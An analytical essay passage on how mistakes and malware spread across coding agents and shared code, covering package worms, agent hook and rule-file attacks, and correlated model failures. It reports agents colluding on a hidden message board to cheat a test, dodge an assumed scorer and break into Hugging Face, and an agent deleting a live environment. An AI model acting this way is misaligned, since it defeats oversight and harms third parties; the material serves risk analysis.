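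Eriksen reports that some agents tried to install the package. The case is good evidence that an invented instruction can reach many repositories without an attacker and that agents will act on it. It is weaker evidence that agents pass such instructions to each other, because people may have done much of the copying. A fork also duplicates a whole repository at once, so the 237 repositories don't represent 237 separate decisions to trust the name.

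### Whether mistakes are selected for spreading

Honest mistakes probably won't spread as designed worms do. Papadopoulos and colleagues needed many rounds of evolution to find texts that survived several hops, and the successful ones contained explicit instructions to pass them on. Texts without clear instructions to do so died out. A wrong rule about certificates contains no such instruction, and nobody has tested hundreds of versions of it to find the one that spreads best.

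Copying favors some mistakes over others, so a mistake can spread widely even though nobody designed it to. Agents and developers make many mistakes, and most never leave the file they started in. The ones that turn up in hundreds of repositories are the few that look plausible, pass the tests and sit in files that other people want. The made-up package name spread because it was in skill files that people copied for other reasons.

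The mind virus experiments offer some support for this. In chains of 20 hops, agents made small changes to the texts as they passed them on, without being asked to, and some of the altered versions infected new agents more easily than the originals. One change that survived replaced an order to act immediately with a milder suggestion. But the texts already contained instructions to spread, so the result shows selection improving an existing worm, but doesn't show it turning an ordinary mistake into one.

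The reply convincingly explains why some mistakes become common, but it doesn't establish that any of them will have a reproduction number above one for long. People notice a case like react-codeshift because it spread, while invented names that don't spread leave no record, so the case doesn't show how often invented names spread. Correct code also gets copied, and developers and scanning tools remove some of the bad code.

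Mistakes that do no visible harm are also more likely to survive and be copied. If a copied rule broke every project that used it, people would delete it within hours. A missing safety check or a reference to a package that doesn't exist can stay in place for months because nothing visibly goes wrong. These mistakes become dangerous when one event can trigger all the copies at once. Before Eriksen registered react-codeshift, anyone else could have published malicious code under that name, and every agent that followed one of those 237 sets of instructions would have installed it.

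## Packages that many repositories depend on

The invented name react-codeshift reached 237 repositories because people or agents copied the skill files that contained it. A popular package can reach far more projects without any copying, because they all install it from the same registry. All projects that update to a new release get the same code, and so do the agents working on those projects.

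Many of those projects include the package only as an indirect dependency, because another package they use needs it. For example, an online shop might use a web framework that needs a logging package, which in turn needs a small package that formats dates. The shop's developers may never have heard of the date package, but a bad release of it can still reach their machines the next time they update their packages.

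A package can also do damage without being part of the finished product. According to *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), npm is the largest registry by number of packages. Projects on npm list developers' tools separately from the packages that the product needs to run. Customers never receive a testing tool, for example, but its installation script runs on the developer's machine, which often holds passwords for the company's other systems.

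### How concentrated dependence is

A small number of packages matter far more than the rest. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, analysed 718,750 packages that they found on PyPI in February 2026, with more than two million dependencies between them. They gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its developers' activity over the previous 90 days, and calculated how much a change in that score would affect the registry as a whole:

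impact = change in the package's score × number of packages that depend on it

The count of dependents includes indirect dependents and the package itself. Suppose a package has a score of 8 and 50,000 dependents. If its developers stop work and the score falls to zero, the registry loses 400,000 points. If the package had ten dependents, the registry would lose only 80 points.

By this measure, 730 packages, or 0.1% of the total, account for about 80% of the possible impact. None of 10,000 randomly drawn sets of 730 packages came close to that share.

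This result is about neglect, so it doesn't mean that a bad release of those 730 packages would affect 80% of projects. The model gives indirect dependencies the same weight as direct ones, and it covers packages on PyPI, not the private applications that companies build with them. But the result depends mostly on how many dependents each package has, because that number varies far more than the maintenance score. The number of dependents also determines how many packages a bad release could reach.

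Tsakpinis and colleagues count 311 of the 730 packages as having a single maintainer. That is probably an overestimate, because they count every repository that belongs to an individual this way, even though the owner may have regular helpers. Additional maintainers can notice a strange release, but they also give an attacker more accounts to try.

An earlier study, *PyPitfall* (2025), found that most packages on PyPI had fewer than two direct dependencies, but some chains of indirect dependencies ran 23 levels deep. One packaging tool, setuptools, made up about 7.3 million of the 48 million entries in the dependency trees of 378,573 packages. The same tool can appear many times in one tree, so 7.3 million is not the number of projects that depend on setuptools.

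### Miasma and durabletask

In May and June 2026, attackers used both the durabletask package and its repository. Durabletask is Microsoft's official Python toolkit for its Azure Durable Task service. It had about 417,000 downloads a month, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*.

On May 19, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of a package to PyPI within 35 minutes. The attacker used a stolen publishing token, a kind of password for releasing packages, to bypass the project's repository and its automatic checks (Kurmi, 2026, *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*). When a program on a Linux machine loaded the package, hidden code collected passwords and keys for cloud services and developer tools. The code could also spread to other machines through the victim's cloud accounts.

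Somebody reported the problem an hour after the last upload, and Microsoft confirmed ten minutes later that the bad versions were gone. The first bad version had been available for at most 105 minutes. At its average rate, the package would have been downloaded about 1,000 times in that period, including some downloads of older, safe versions.

On June 5, the attacker returned and changed the repository instead of the package. A commit to Azure/durabletask, disguised as a routine code change, added five files. One was a 4.6-megabyte script for stealing passwords. Each of the other four was meant to make a different developer tool run it:

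- A settings file for Claude Code contained a SessionStart hook that ran the script at the start of every session.
- A settings file for Google's Gemini CLI contained the same hook.
- A rule file for Cursor told the agent to run the script because the project supposedly needed it for setup.
- A task file for the code editor VS Code ran the script when somebody opened the folder, with no AI agent involved.

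Only the Cursor file relied on a model following an instruction. Kurmi warns that the script runs as soon as a developer opens the repository. This warning is slightly too strong for Claude Code, which doesn't run hooks in interactive sessions until the user trusts the folder. But a developer who worked on the project every day would probably have trusted the folder long before.

Hours after the commit, GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to four of Microsoft's GitHub organisations. This took 105 seconds, from 16:00:50 to 16:02:35 UTC, which suggests an automated process. Developers could still have downloaded the infected files in the hours before that, a period that The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) leaves out when it gives 105 seconds as the time GitHub took to contain the attack.

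### What investigators have and haven't established

Kurmi confirmed that GitHub had disabled all 73 repositories, but he documents malicious files only in Azure/durabletask. Several reports, including The Hacker News (2026) and Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), describe all 73 as compromised, which goes beyond the published evidence. Hill's *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach* refers more cautiously to "at least one" affected repository.

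"We temporarily removed some repositories as we investigated potential malicious content," a Microsoft spokesperson told Expert Insights. The spokesperson added that all of them were back online by June 9, after review. Microsoft also notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded content from the affected repositories. In its statement, Microsoft didn't say how many repositories it had found malware in.

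It is also unclear why GitHub chose those 73 repositories. Kurmi found that 16 similar Azure repositories were still available and concluded that GitHub had chosen precisely. OpenSourceMalware thought GitHub had disabled repositories more broadly, based on who owned them, because the list included documentation for Windows drivers, which has little to do with durabletask. GitHub may have disabled every repository that the stolen account could change. That would fit both observations, but it is a guess.

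How the attacker got back into the project matters more for the argument about agents. The June commit carried the name of the contributor whose account the attacker had used in May. Kurmi gives three possible explanations. Microsoft may not have replaced all the stolen passwords, the attacker may have used somebody else's account and faked the name, or the contributor may have opened an infected repository in an AI coding tool and had a new set of passwords stolen. The third would be a clear case of contagion through a coding tool, but the first is at least as plausible and doesn't require a coding agent.

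The link to Miasma, a worm that had infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages by June 1, was also uncertain at first. OpenSourceMalware called it "circumstantial" before anyone had published an analysis of the code. The planted files have since made the link much stronger. According to The Hacker News (2026), Miasma's operators used nearly the same method on mantine-datatable, a project for displaying tables on web pages, and four related repositories. They also made the project's test command run the malware, so an agent that a developer had only asked to run the tests could have started it.

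### From Shai-Hulud to ChainDrop

Miasma belongs to a family of worms that began with Shai-Hulud in September 2025. The Next Web calls Shai-Hulud the first self-replicating malware seen on npm. A similar npm worm called SANDWORM_MODE followed in February 2026. In mid-May, a criminal group called TeamPCP published the code of a newer version, Mini Shai-Hulud. Other attackers could then adapt it, and Miasma was one of the results.

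A related set of malicious packages on PyPI included software for biological research. The Hacker News reports that the packages contained a code comment meant to mislead AI systems that scan for malware. Attackers can therefore use the text in a package to target the tools that check it as well as the agents that install it.

ChainDrop, another variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, was much larger. On August 4, 2026, attackers took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a package for storing data. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), keyv was downloaded more than 600 million times in the previous month, and keyv and the maintainer's other packages were downloaded more than 1.3 billion times in total.

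Microsoft describes how the worm spread:

1. A developer or an automatic build server installs an infected package. Its installation script starts the malware before the installation has finished.
2. The malware searches the machine for passwords and tokens, then tests what they can open.
3. If it finds an npm publishing token, it lists the packages that the token's owner can publish.
4. It downloads each package, adds a copy of itself, raises the last part of the version number (from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2, for example) and publishes the result.
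5. If it finds a GitHub token, it can also add settings files for Claude Code and VS Code to the victim's repositories, so that opening one of them starts the malware again.

The new version number in the fourth step makes the infected release look like a routine fix. Any project that accepts such fixes and has no lockfile pinning an earlier version will install it automatically.

Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages. The security company StepSecurity counted 444, the figure often quoted, and 2,212 malicious versions, as BTW Media reports. According to SecurityWeek, all of those versions appeared in less than four hours. Aikido counted at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026). Because Aikido counted more packages but fewer versions than StepSecurity, the two companies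 must have counted different things or seen different parts of the attack, not just counted at different times.

One stolen token is enough to infect every package its owner publishes, so none of these figures is the number of separate break-ins. If owners published 20 packages on average, about 22 stolen tokens could account for 444 infected packages.

Downloads are an even less reliable guide to the number of victims. At its usual rate, keyv would get more than three million downloads in four hours. Yet Unit 42 (2026), a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, detected the malware running in ten environments. The true number is surely higher, since Unit 42 can't monitor most of the world's computers. Still, many downloads are of older versions or come from automatic systems that repeatedly fetch the same package, so three million downloads might infect far fewer machines.

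The worm's reproduction number depends on who installs the package as well as how many do. Most victims can't pass the worm on, because they install packages but don't publish any. If 10,000 machines install an infected release before npm removes it, and one in 1,000 holds a usable publishing token, the worm reaches ten new package owners on average and the outbreak grows. If npm removes the release after 500 installations, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out.

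### How much of this applies to an agent's own mistakes

These attacks are strong evidence that the same harmful code can reach many projects within hours. They also support the premise that recipients respond in the same way, at least to installation scripts.

These attacks are much weaker evidence about coding agents. The attackers got in with stolen passwords, and a conventional program made the copies. Microsoft describes the settings files for Claude Code and VS Code as a secondary route. Where a hook started the malware, the agent program triggered the harmful command without any decision by the model. The published accounts don't establish whether any Cursor agent followed the rule to run the script. If every coding agent had refused suspicious instructions, ChainDrop could still have spread through npm.

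Suppose an agent makes the harmful change itself. A developer asks it to simplify a popular package that deletes temporary files. The agent removes a check that keeps the package from deleting anything outside its own folder. The tests pass, the maintainer approves the change, and the new release goes out.

This release would reach other projects the same way an infected one would, including projects that depend on the package only indirectly. Their developers would have no reason to think an agent had produced it. The agents' own software is another shared point of failure. In 2025, an attacker inserted instructions to delete users' files into Amazon's Q coding extension.

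But the faulty release would not infect other packages. ChainDrop could spread from one maintainer to unrelated ones because it carried a program that stole and used their tokens. The agent's mistake contains no such program, so it would be a common-cause failure. Other agents might imitate the faulty code, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, but that would take far longer than the few hours ChainDrop took. The mistake could affect much of the world's software at once only if it were in one of the few packages that much of that software uses.

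Harm from the missing check might also be more spread out over time than harm from malware. An infected package runs its script during installation, so many machines run the malware soon after the release. The missing check would matter only when a program used the package to delete something outside its folder. Some projects might lose files on the day of the release, others months later, and most never. A fault that appears on a fixed date, or whenever a shared service stops responding, could still make all the projects fail together.

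An honest mistake is more dangerous than an attack in one respect, because it is harder to notice. Many of ChainDrop's releases had no matching change in the package's public repository, which is a useful warning sign. The agent's release would come from the real maintainer, with a matching commit and a plausible description.

This difference weakens one of the best defences against package worms. Microsoft recommends an npm setting that makes a project wait before installing a new release. A one-day delay would have protected a project from all three bad versions of durabletask, because Microsoft removed them in under two hours. It would also slow a worm, since fewer machines would install each infected package before the registry removed it. But waiting helps only if somebody finds the fault in the meantime. A package with a missing safety check would look safe after a day without complaints,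 and the waiting projects would install it.

The damage from these worms is also weak evidence of how bad a destructive failure could be, because they were mainly meant to steal. A thief usually wants the victim's computers to keep working, to avoid attention and collect more passwords. The attackers could have used the same access to do other kinds of harm. Microsoft found that one part of ChainDrop could carry out a destructive action if somebody cancelled a stolen token. Unit 42 found that the attackers could send new code to infected machines, so they could have changed the worm's purpose after it had spread. Nobody can redirect an agent's mistake in this way, so the harm depends on what the faulty code does and where people use it.

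## Monorepos and package stores shared inside one organisation

Two agents at the same company often run the same model, load the same instruction file, read the same code and install packages from the same internal store. They may also have permission to change all of these. Projects that install the same public package, by contrast, may have nothing else in common. It is therefore easiest for harmful content to reach many agents, and for those agents to respond alike, inside one organisation.

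If agents that share code inside one company all fail at once, severe harm is less likely unless outsiders depend on the company's systems or the agents can reach other people's computers.

### What a monorepo changes

Suppose a company has 300 projects, each in its own repository, and all of them use one shared library for calling other servers. If the library's team releases a version with a mistake, each project gets the mistake only when somebody updates that project's lockfile. If the projects were in a monorepo instead, they would usually build from the library's current version in the repository, so all 300 would get the mistake at their next build after somebody merged it.

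An instruction file at the top of a monorepo has a similar reach. Suppose Monday's agent had put its rule about turning off certificate checks there, and somebody removed it three hours later. If the company's agents start 2,000 sessions an hour, 6,000 sessions would have loaded the rule by then. If the same work were split evenly across 300 separate repositories, the rule would have reached only the 20 sessions in its own repository.

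A monorepo may cause no more harm on average than separate repositories. If each of the 300 separate files is as likely to pick up a bad rule as the single top-level file, the company with separate repositories gets 300 times as many bad rules, but each reaches 1/300 as many sessions. The average number of affected sessions is the same, but in the monorepo they are affected at once. The average may even be lower in the monorepo, because a company can guard one important file more closely than 300 minor ones.

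A monorepo also makes some mistakes easier to catch and fix. When somebody proposes a change to the shared library, continuous integration can run the tests of all 300 projects before anyone merges it. With separate repositories, the library's team may not know which projects use it. In a monorepo, one search can find every copy of a flaw and one commit can correct them all. The invented package name react-codeshift was in 237 repositories, so removing it meant editing each repository or persuading the repository's owner to edit it.

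These protections work better for code than for guidance. Tests can show that a change to the library breaks the refund feature, but they don't normally show what agents will do after reading a new rule.

A monorepo may also affect what code agents copy. Sun and colleagues found that agents imitate unsafe code from elsewhere in a project, which in a monorepo can include every other team's work. Agents could also imitate those teams' good code, and the experiment didn't compare repository layouts, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

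An internal package store involves a similar trade-off. Many companies run one to hold their own packages and copies of public ones. A bad release in the store can reach every agent in the company, but the security team can also block it for everyone by removing it from that one place.

### Thousands of agents at work

The most detailed account of many agents sharing a codebase is Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. It describes how Cursor's agents built a web browser with almost no human help. Thousands of agents worked on it over one week, though most runs had no more than several hundred at once. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, a bad commit that went unnoticed for ten minutes would have about 170 newer commits on top of it.

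Planning agents divided the project into tasks and assigned them to workers. Each worker had its own copy of the repository but no information about the wider system, and it sent no messages to other workers. When a worker finished, it sent a summary to the planner that had assigned its task. Workers therefore affected each other mainly through the code and the plans.

At first, the system required every commit to be correct. A typo or a change to a shared interface could then halt the whole project, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Vague instructions also caused problems. When told to implement web standards, agents spent their time on obscure features that few people use. Lin concludes that agents will follow even bad instructions to the end.

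But the agents also repaired a lot. Lin reports that after Cursor allowed some errors in commits, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed low and steady. In a later run, agents badly broke the codebase by splitting it into many separate parts, but they had it working again within a few days.

Lin gives no error counts, and Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that large groups of agents work well. The evidence for repairs is also most convincing for errors that are easy to see, such as code that won't compile. Lin says agents didn't always notice memory leaks, where a program gradually uses up a computer's memory, and that Cursor had to add tools to deal with them. Agents would probably overlook a missing security check at least as easily.

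Cursor didn't intend its browser for outside use, so the browser's flaws couldn't hurt customers. Other software written by large numbers of agents does reach customers. In November 2026 Amazon offered the public AWS Emulator, a program that imitates its cloud services on a developer's own computer. Goldberg (2026) states in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of it.

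Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. Both rely on Anthropic's own count. Neither that count nor the company's statement that Claude writes most of its code shows how many of these agents share a repository or an instruction file.

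Anthropic says an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A billion decisions a month is about 1.3 million an hour, so a shared error that lasted only an hour could affect a great many of them.

A monitor of this kind is well suited to stopping a command that would delete a database, but it is less likely to detect that thousands of agents have started leaving out the same safety check, because each omission looks minor. Anthropic has a second system that examines agents' work afterwards, and says its monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. This second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them.

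### Amazon's outages

Press reports have linked several outages at Amazon to AI coding tools. Amazon disputes much of this coverage, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure caused by AI.

The earliest incident happened in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, who did not need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

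Amazon blames user error, saying that somebody misconfigured the access controls and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or none. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the outage, and it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

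The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can make a bad choice and overly broad permissions can let it act on that choice. Amazon's reply doesn't mention the deletion. On either account, one agent damaged one service, so the failure was local.

The outages of March 2026 were much larger. On March 2, Amazon's shopping site showed wrong delivery times at checkout. During a six-hour outage on March 5, many shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages*, which draws on internal documents obtained by Business Insider, puts the losses at about 120,000 orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5. According to the documents, Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the triggers on March 2, and the March 5 outage was caused by a change made without formal approval.

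The Financial Times counted four serious incidents in one week and saw two versions of a document that Amazon had prepared for a meeting about them. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

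Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon doesn't consider AI the cause of that incident, and says that its systems let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have".

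The accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this. The documents described by NDTV instead required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems for 90 days. That rule would be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied whether or not an engineer had used AI.

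Even on Amazon's own account, the wiki incident is relevant to shared code. An AI tool based its advice on an outdated page that many people could use, and an engineer followed the advice. The rule about certificate checks would do harm in much the same way, except that at Amazon an engineer, rather than an agent, acted on the text. Other tools that drew on the same page might have given the same advice, but Amazon describes only one engineer who followed it, so the incident isn't an example of many agents failing together.

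The March 5 outage led to more than 50 times as many lost orders, but nobody has shown that AI played any part in it. It is better evidence of how much damage a single change can do when a company's systems depend on one another, whoever makes the change.

### The message board in OpenAI's package store

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. This is probably the hack that Reed and colleagues cited as the work of a single agent. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove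 confidential information from their report.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and each was supposed to work alone. But they installed packages from the same internal store, which doesn't keep its users' activity separate. Some agents that were looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of other agents there. Late on July 8, one of them left a message in the store asking for help.

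More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours. By July 13 about 1,200 had used it, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The board grew partly because agents attracted each other and partly because OpenAI launched new groups of agents on July 10 and 11.

The agents had a common motive to cheat because many of their tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the chosen flaw can't be used to break in. They didn't intend this, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating. The agents had reason to cooperate because a general way to cheat, once one agent found it, would help hundreds of others. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

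The agents also shared a mistake. They concluded from the test's published paper that a scorer would check their work for signs of cheating, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI didn't use such a scorer. Because the agents were talking to each other, it is hard to tell how many would have made this mistake independently.

The attack grew out of the same effort. Agents hoped that data stored on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the open internet and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to read private files on the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and around 700 took part in total. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside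 their task, but joined because they expected useful results and were inclined to help their peers.

Early on July 12, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

There had been an earlier board like this one. By June 26, agents were leaving each other messages in the package store, and on July 4 their activity overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the messages. New agents started running on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours some were communicating through the store again.

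The new agents couldn't have learned this from the old messages, which had been erased. They ran the same kinds of model, faced the same kinds of task and used the same kind of store, so a common cause is the more likely explanation for the board's return. Training may have contributed, since OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. Erasing the shared content left in place the conditions that had led agents to write the messages. Contagion became important later, when agents joined the attack soon after finding the board.

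### From a message board to shared code

The incident is strong evidence that agents can affect each other through a shared store even when their developer intends to isolate them, but weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary programming. These agents' task was to break into software, which gave them far more reason to attack another company than an agent fixing a shopping site would have. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's usual filters against harmful cyber activity for the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran a different model, which OpenAI describes as a highly persistent research model that it didn't intend to release.

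Impossible tasks do occur in ordinary programming, though. A test may check for something the program can't do, or may need a server that no longer exists. In a monorepo, one broken test could block hundreds of agents at once and give all of them a reason to disable it. Cursor's agents similarly converged on a single error, though they were trying to fix it.

The agents' messages were in the package store's cache, not in source code. Later agents did not load them automatically at the start of a session, as they would an instruction file, and nobody merged them into a product. The agents also communicated deliberately, asking and answering questions and assigning each other work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active. A copied flaw spreads without such communication, so the speed of the attack is weak evidence of how fast a bad rule or unsafe code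 would spread.

Wijk and colleagues also warn about their own evidence. They relied on AI agents to read much of it because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

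Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board. The 1,200 that did were 6% of the fleet if it had 20,000 agents, and less if it had more. The figure of over 90% applies only to agents that were active on the board during the attack. Many of those had been looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, so the rest of the fleet might not have responded the same way. But the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into its systems even though they were at most 3.5% of the fleet.

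## Whether agents given the same input fail in the same way

A harmful file can reach thousands of agents without causing thousands of failures, because the agents may respond to it differently. The effect of a bad rule, an unclear requirement or unsafe example code depends on which model reads it and what the user has asked for, whereas the effect of an installation script does not.

Many agents can fail together even if they don't all respond alike. Suppose 10,000 agents read a bad rule on the same morning, and each has a 30% chance of following it. Even if they decide independently, about 3,000 will follow it that day. Random differences between agents reduce the number of failures but don't spread them out over time. Similarity matters more for the worst case, in which nearly every agent follows the rule, and for whether a second agent would catch the first one's mistake or repeat it.

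### Forty-eight programs from one specification

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. It works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, then ran the programs on a million random test cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

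In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used the original specification, for a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran 23 models in five agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an entrance test of 200 cases. They then ran those 48 programs on the same million cases and counted any difference from a reference program's output as a failure.

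More than half of the programs (27) never failed. To find out whether the other 21 failed independently, Ron and colleagues took each program's own failure rate and calculated how often two or more would fail on the same input by coincidence. The answer was 115.36 of the million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 10.74. The actual number was 429:

z = (429 − 115.36) / 10.74 = 29.20

The result was therefore more than 29 standard deviations above what independence predicts, far too many for coincidence to explain.

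Using a different agent program reduced identical failures only a little. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs written by different agent programs, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs (65%) written by the same agent program.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

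An ambiguity in the specification caused a smaller group of failures, because it didn't say which of two angles to measure. Measuring either angle gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the answers differed in very close cases. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the geometry mistake looks more like the result of a hard problem than of an unclear instruction.

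Ambiguity could still be a bigger problem in a shared repository than in this experiment, where the agents worked separately. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads a requirement may repeat the misreading in both its code and its tests, so the tests pass. Agents in a shared repository routinely read each other's code and tests, so a second agent can pick up the error from the first.

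### What voting did and didn't fix

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide each answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%.

The drop in the mean makes voting look somewhat better than it was, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program mean. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Two good programs can easily outvote one bad one, but voting doesn't help when two of the three make the same mistake. No group failed on more than 419 inputs. A simple explanation that fits the published figures is that 18 of the 48 programs all failed on those 419 inputs. Nearly a third of the groups would then contain at least two of the 18 and fail on all 419.

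The experiment used one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions. It also produced only one program for each combination of model, agent program and language, so it can't show how much two runs of the same agent would differ.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compare repeated attempts by the same model. They collected solutions to 224 programming-competition problems from 12 models and calculated how much a majority vote among three solutions would improve reliability if failures were independent. Groups from a single model achieved 27% of that improvement, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Voting among one model's programs would have achieved nothing if they always failed identically, so chance does make instances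 of the same model differ, but not by much.

Changing the style of the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. Failures were also more alike, especially among programs from the same model, on extreme inputs such as the largest allowed number, where a second opinion would be most useful.

Some failures that looked different had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. The models were mostly small or old, so the percentages may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

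### Whether different companies' models err together

Models from different companies sometimes make exactly the same coding mistake. As far as anyone knows, the made-up package name react-codeshift came from a single model, but several models have invented some of the same names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, April 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 40,000 programming prompts each, and all five invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of all four companies' models.

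Most invented names are probably less widely shared. Churilov cites an earlier study of 2024 models in which 81% of the names each appeared in only one model's output. Registries also block some names, and people had registered only about 1% of the invented names in his data within six months. So models do share this mistake, but attackers don't yet seem to exploit it often.

Models can also share a weakness without making the same mistake. *CrossSWE* (2026) tested five models on tasks that required coordinated changes across several repositories. Every model failed most often because its changes didn't fit together, which accounted for 29% to 44% of failures in the four models whose figures the paper gives. But two agents with this weakness may fail on different tasks and in different ways.

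The largest measurements come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

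Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by checking how often other models chose each wrong answer. It compares 38 models on ten sets of questions, using a scale on which zero means no more shared failure than chance and one is the maximum. The pairs of models whose writing was most alike averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing very different models therefore roughly halved the shared failure beyond chance but didn't remove it.

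Tieman and Markou measured similarity by using a compression program to look for patterns that two models' answers had in common. Comparing the meaning of the answers instead didn't identify the pairs that failed more independently. A company that picks two models because they come from different providers, or because their answers read differently, may get less protection than it expects.

### Capability and shared misinformation

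In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied agents that trade in financial markets. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest of the decision was more alike among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the result is probably less certain than the significance tests suggest.

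Ross and colleagues also calculated how much a larger mix of models would help. If N models have an average correlation of ρ, and σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In their data, the second part was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance. Most of that reduction would come from the first few models. With the same correlation, three models would bring the variance down to about 65% of the single-model variance, and ten to about 53%.

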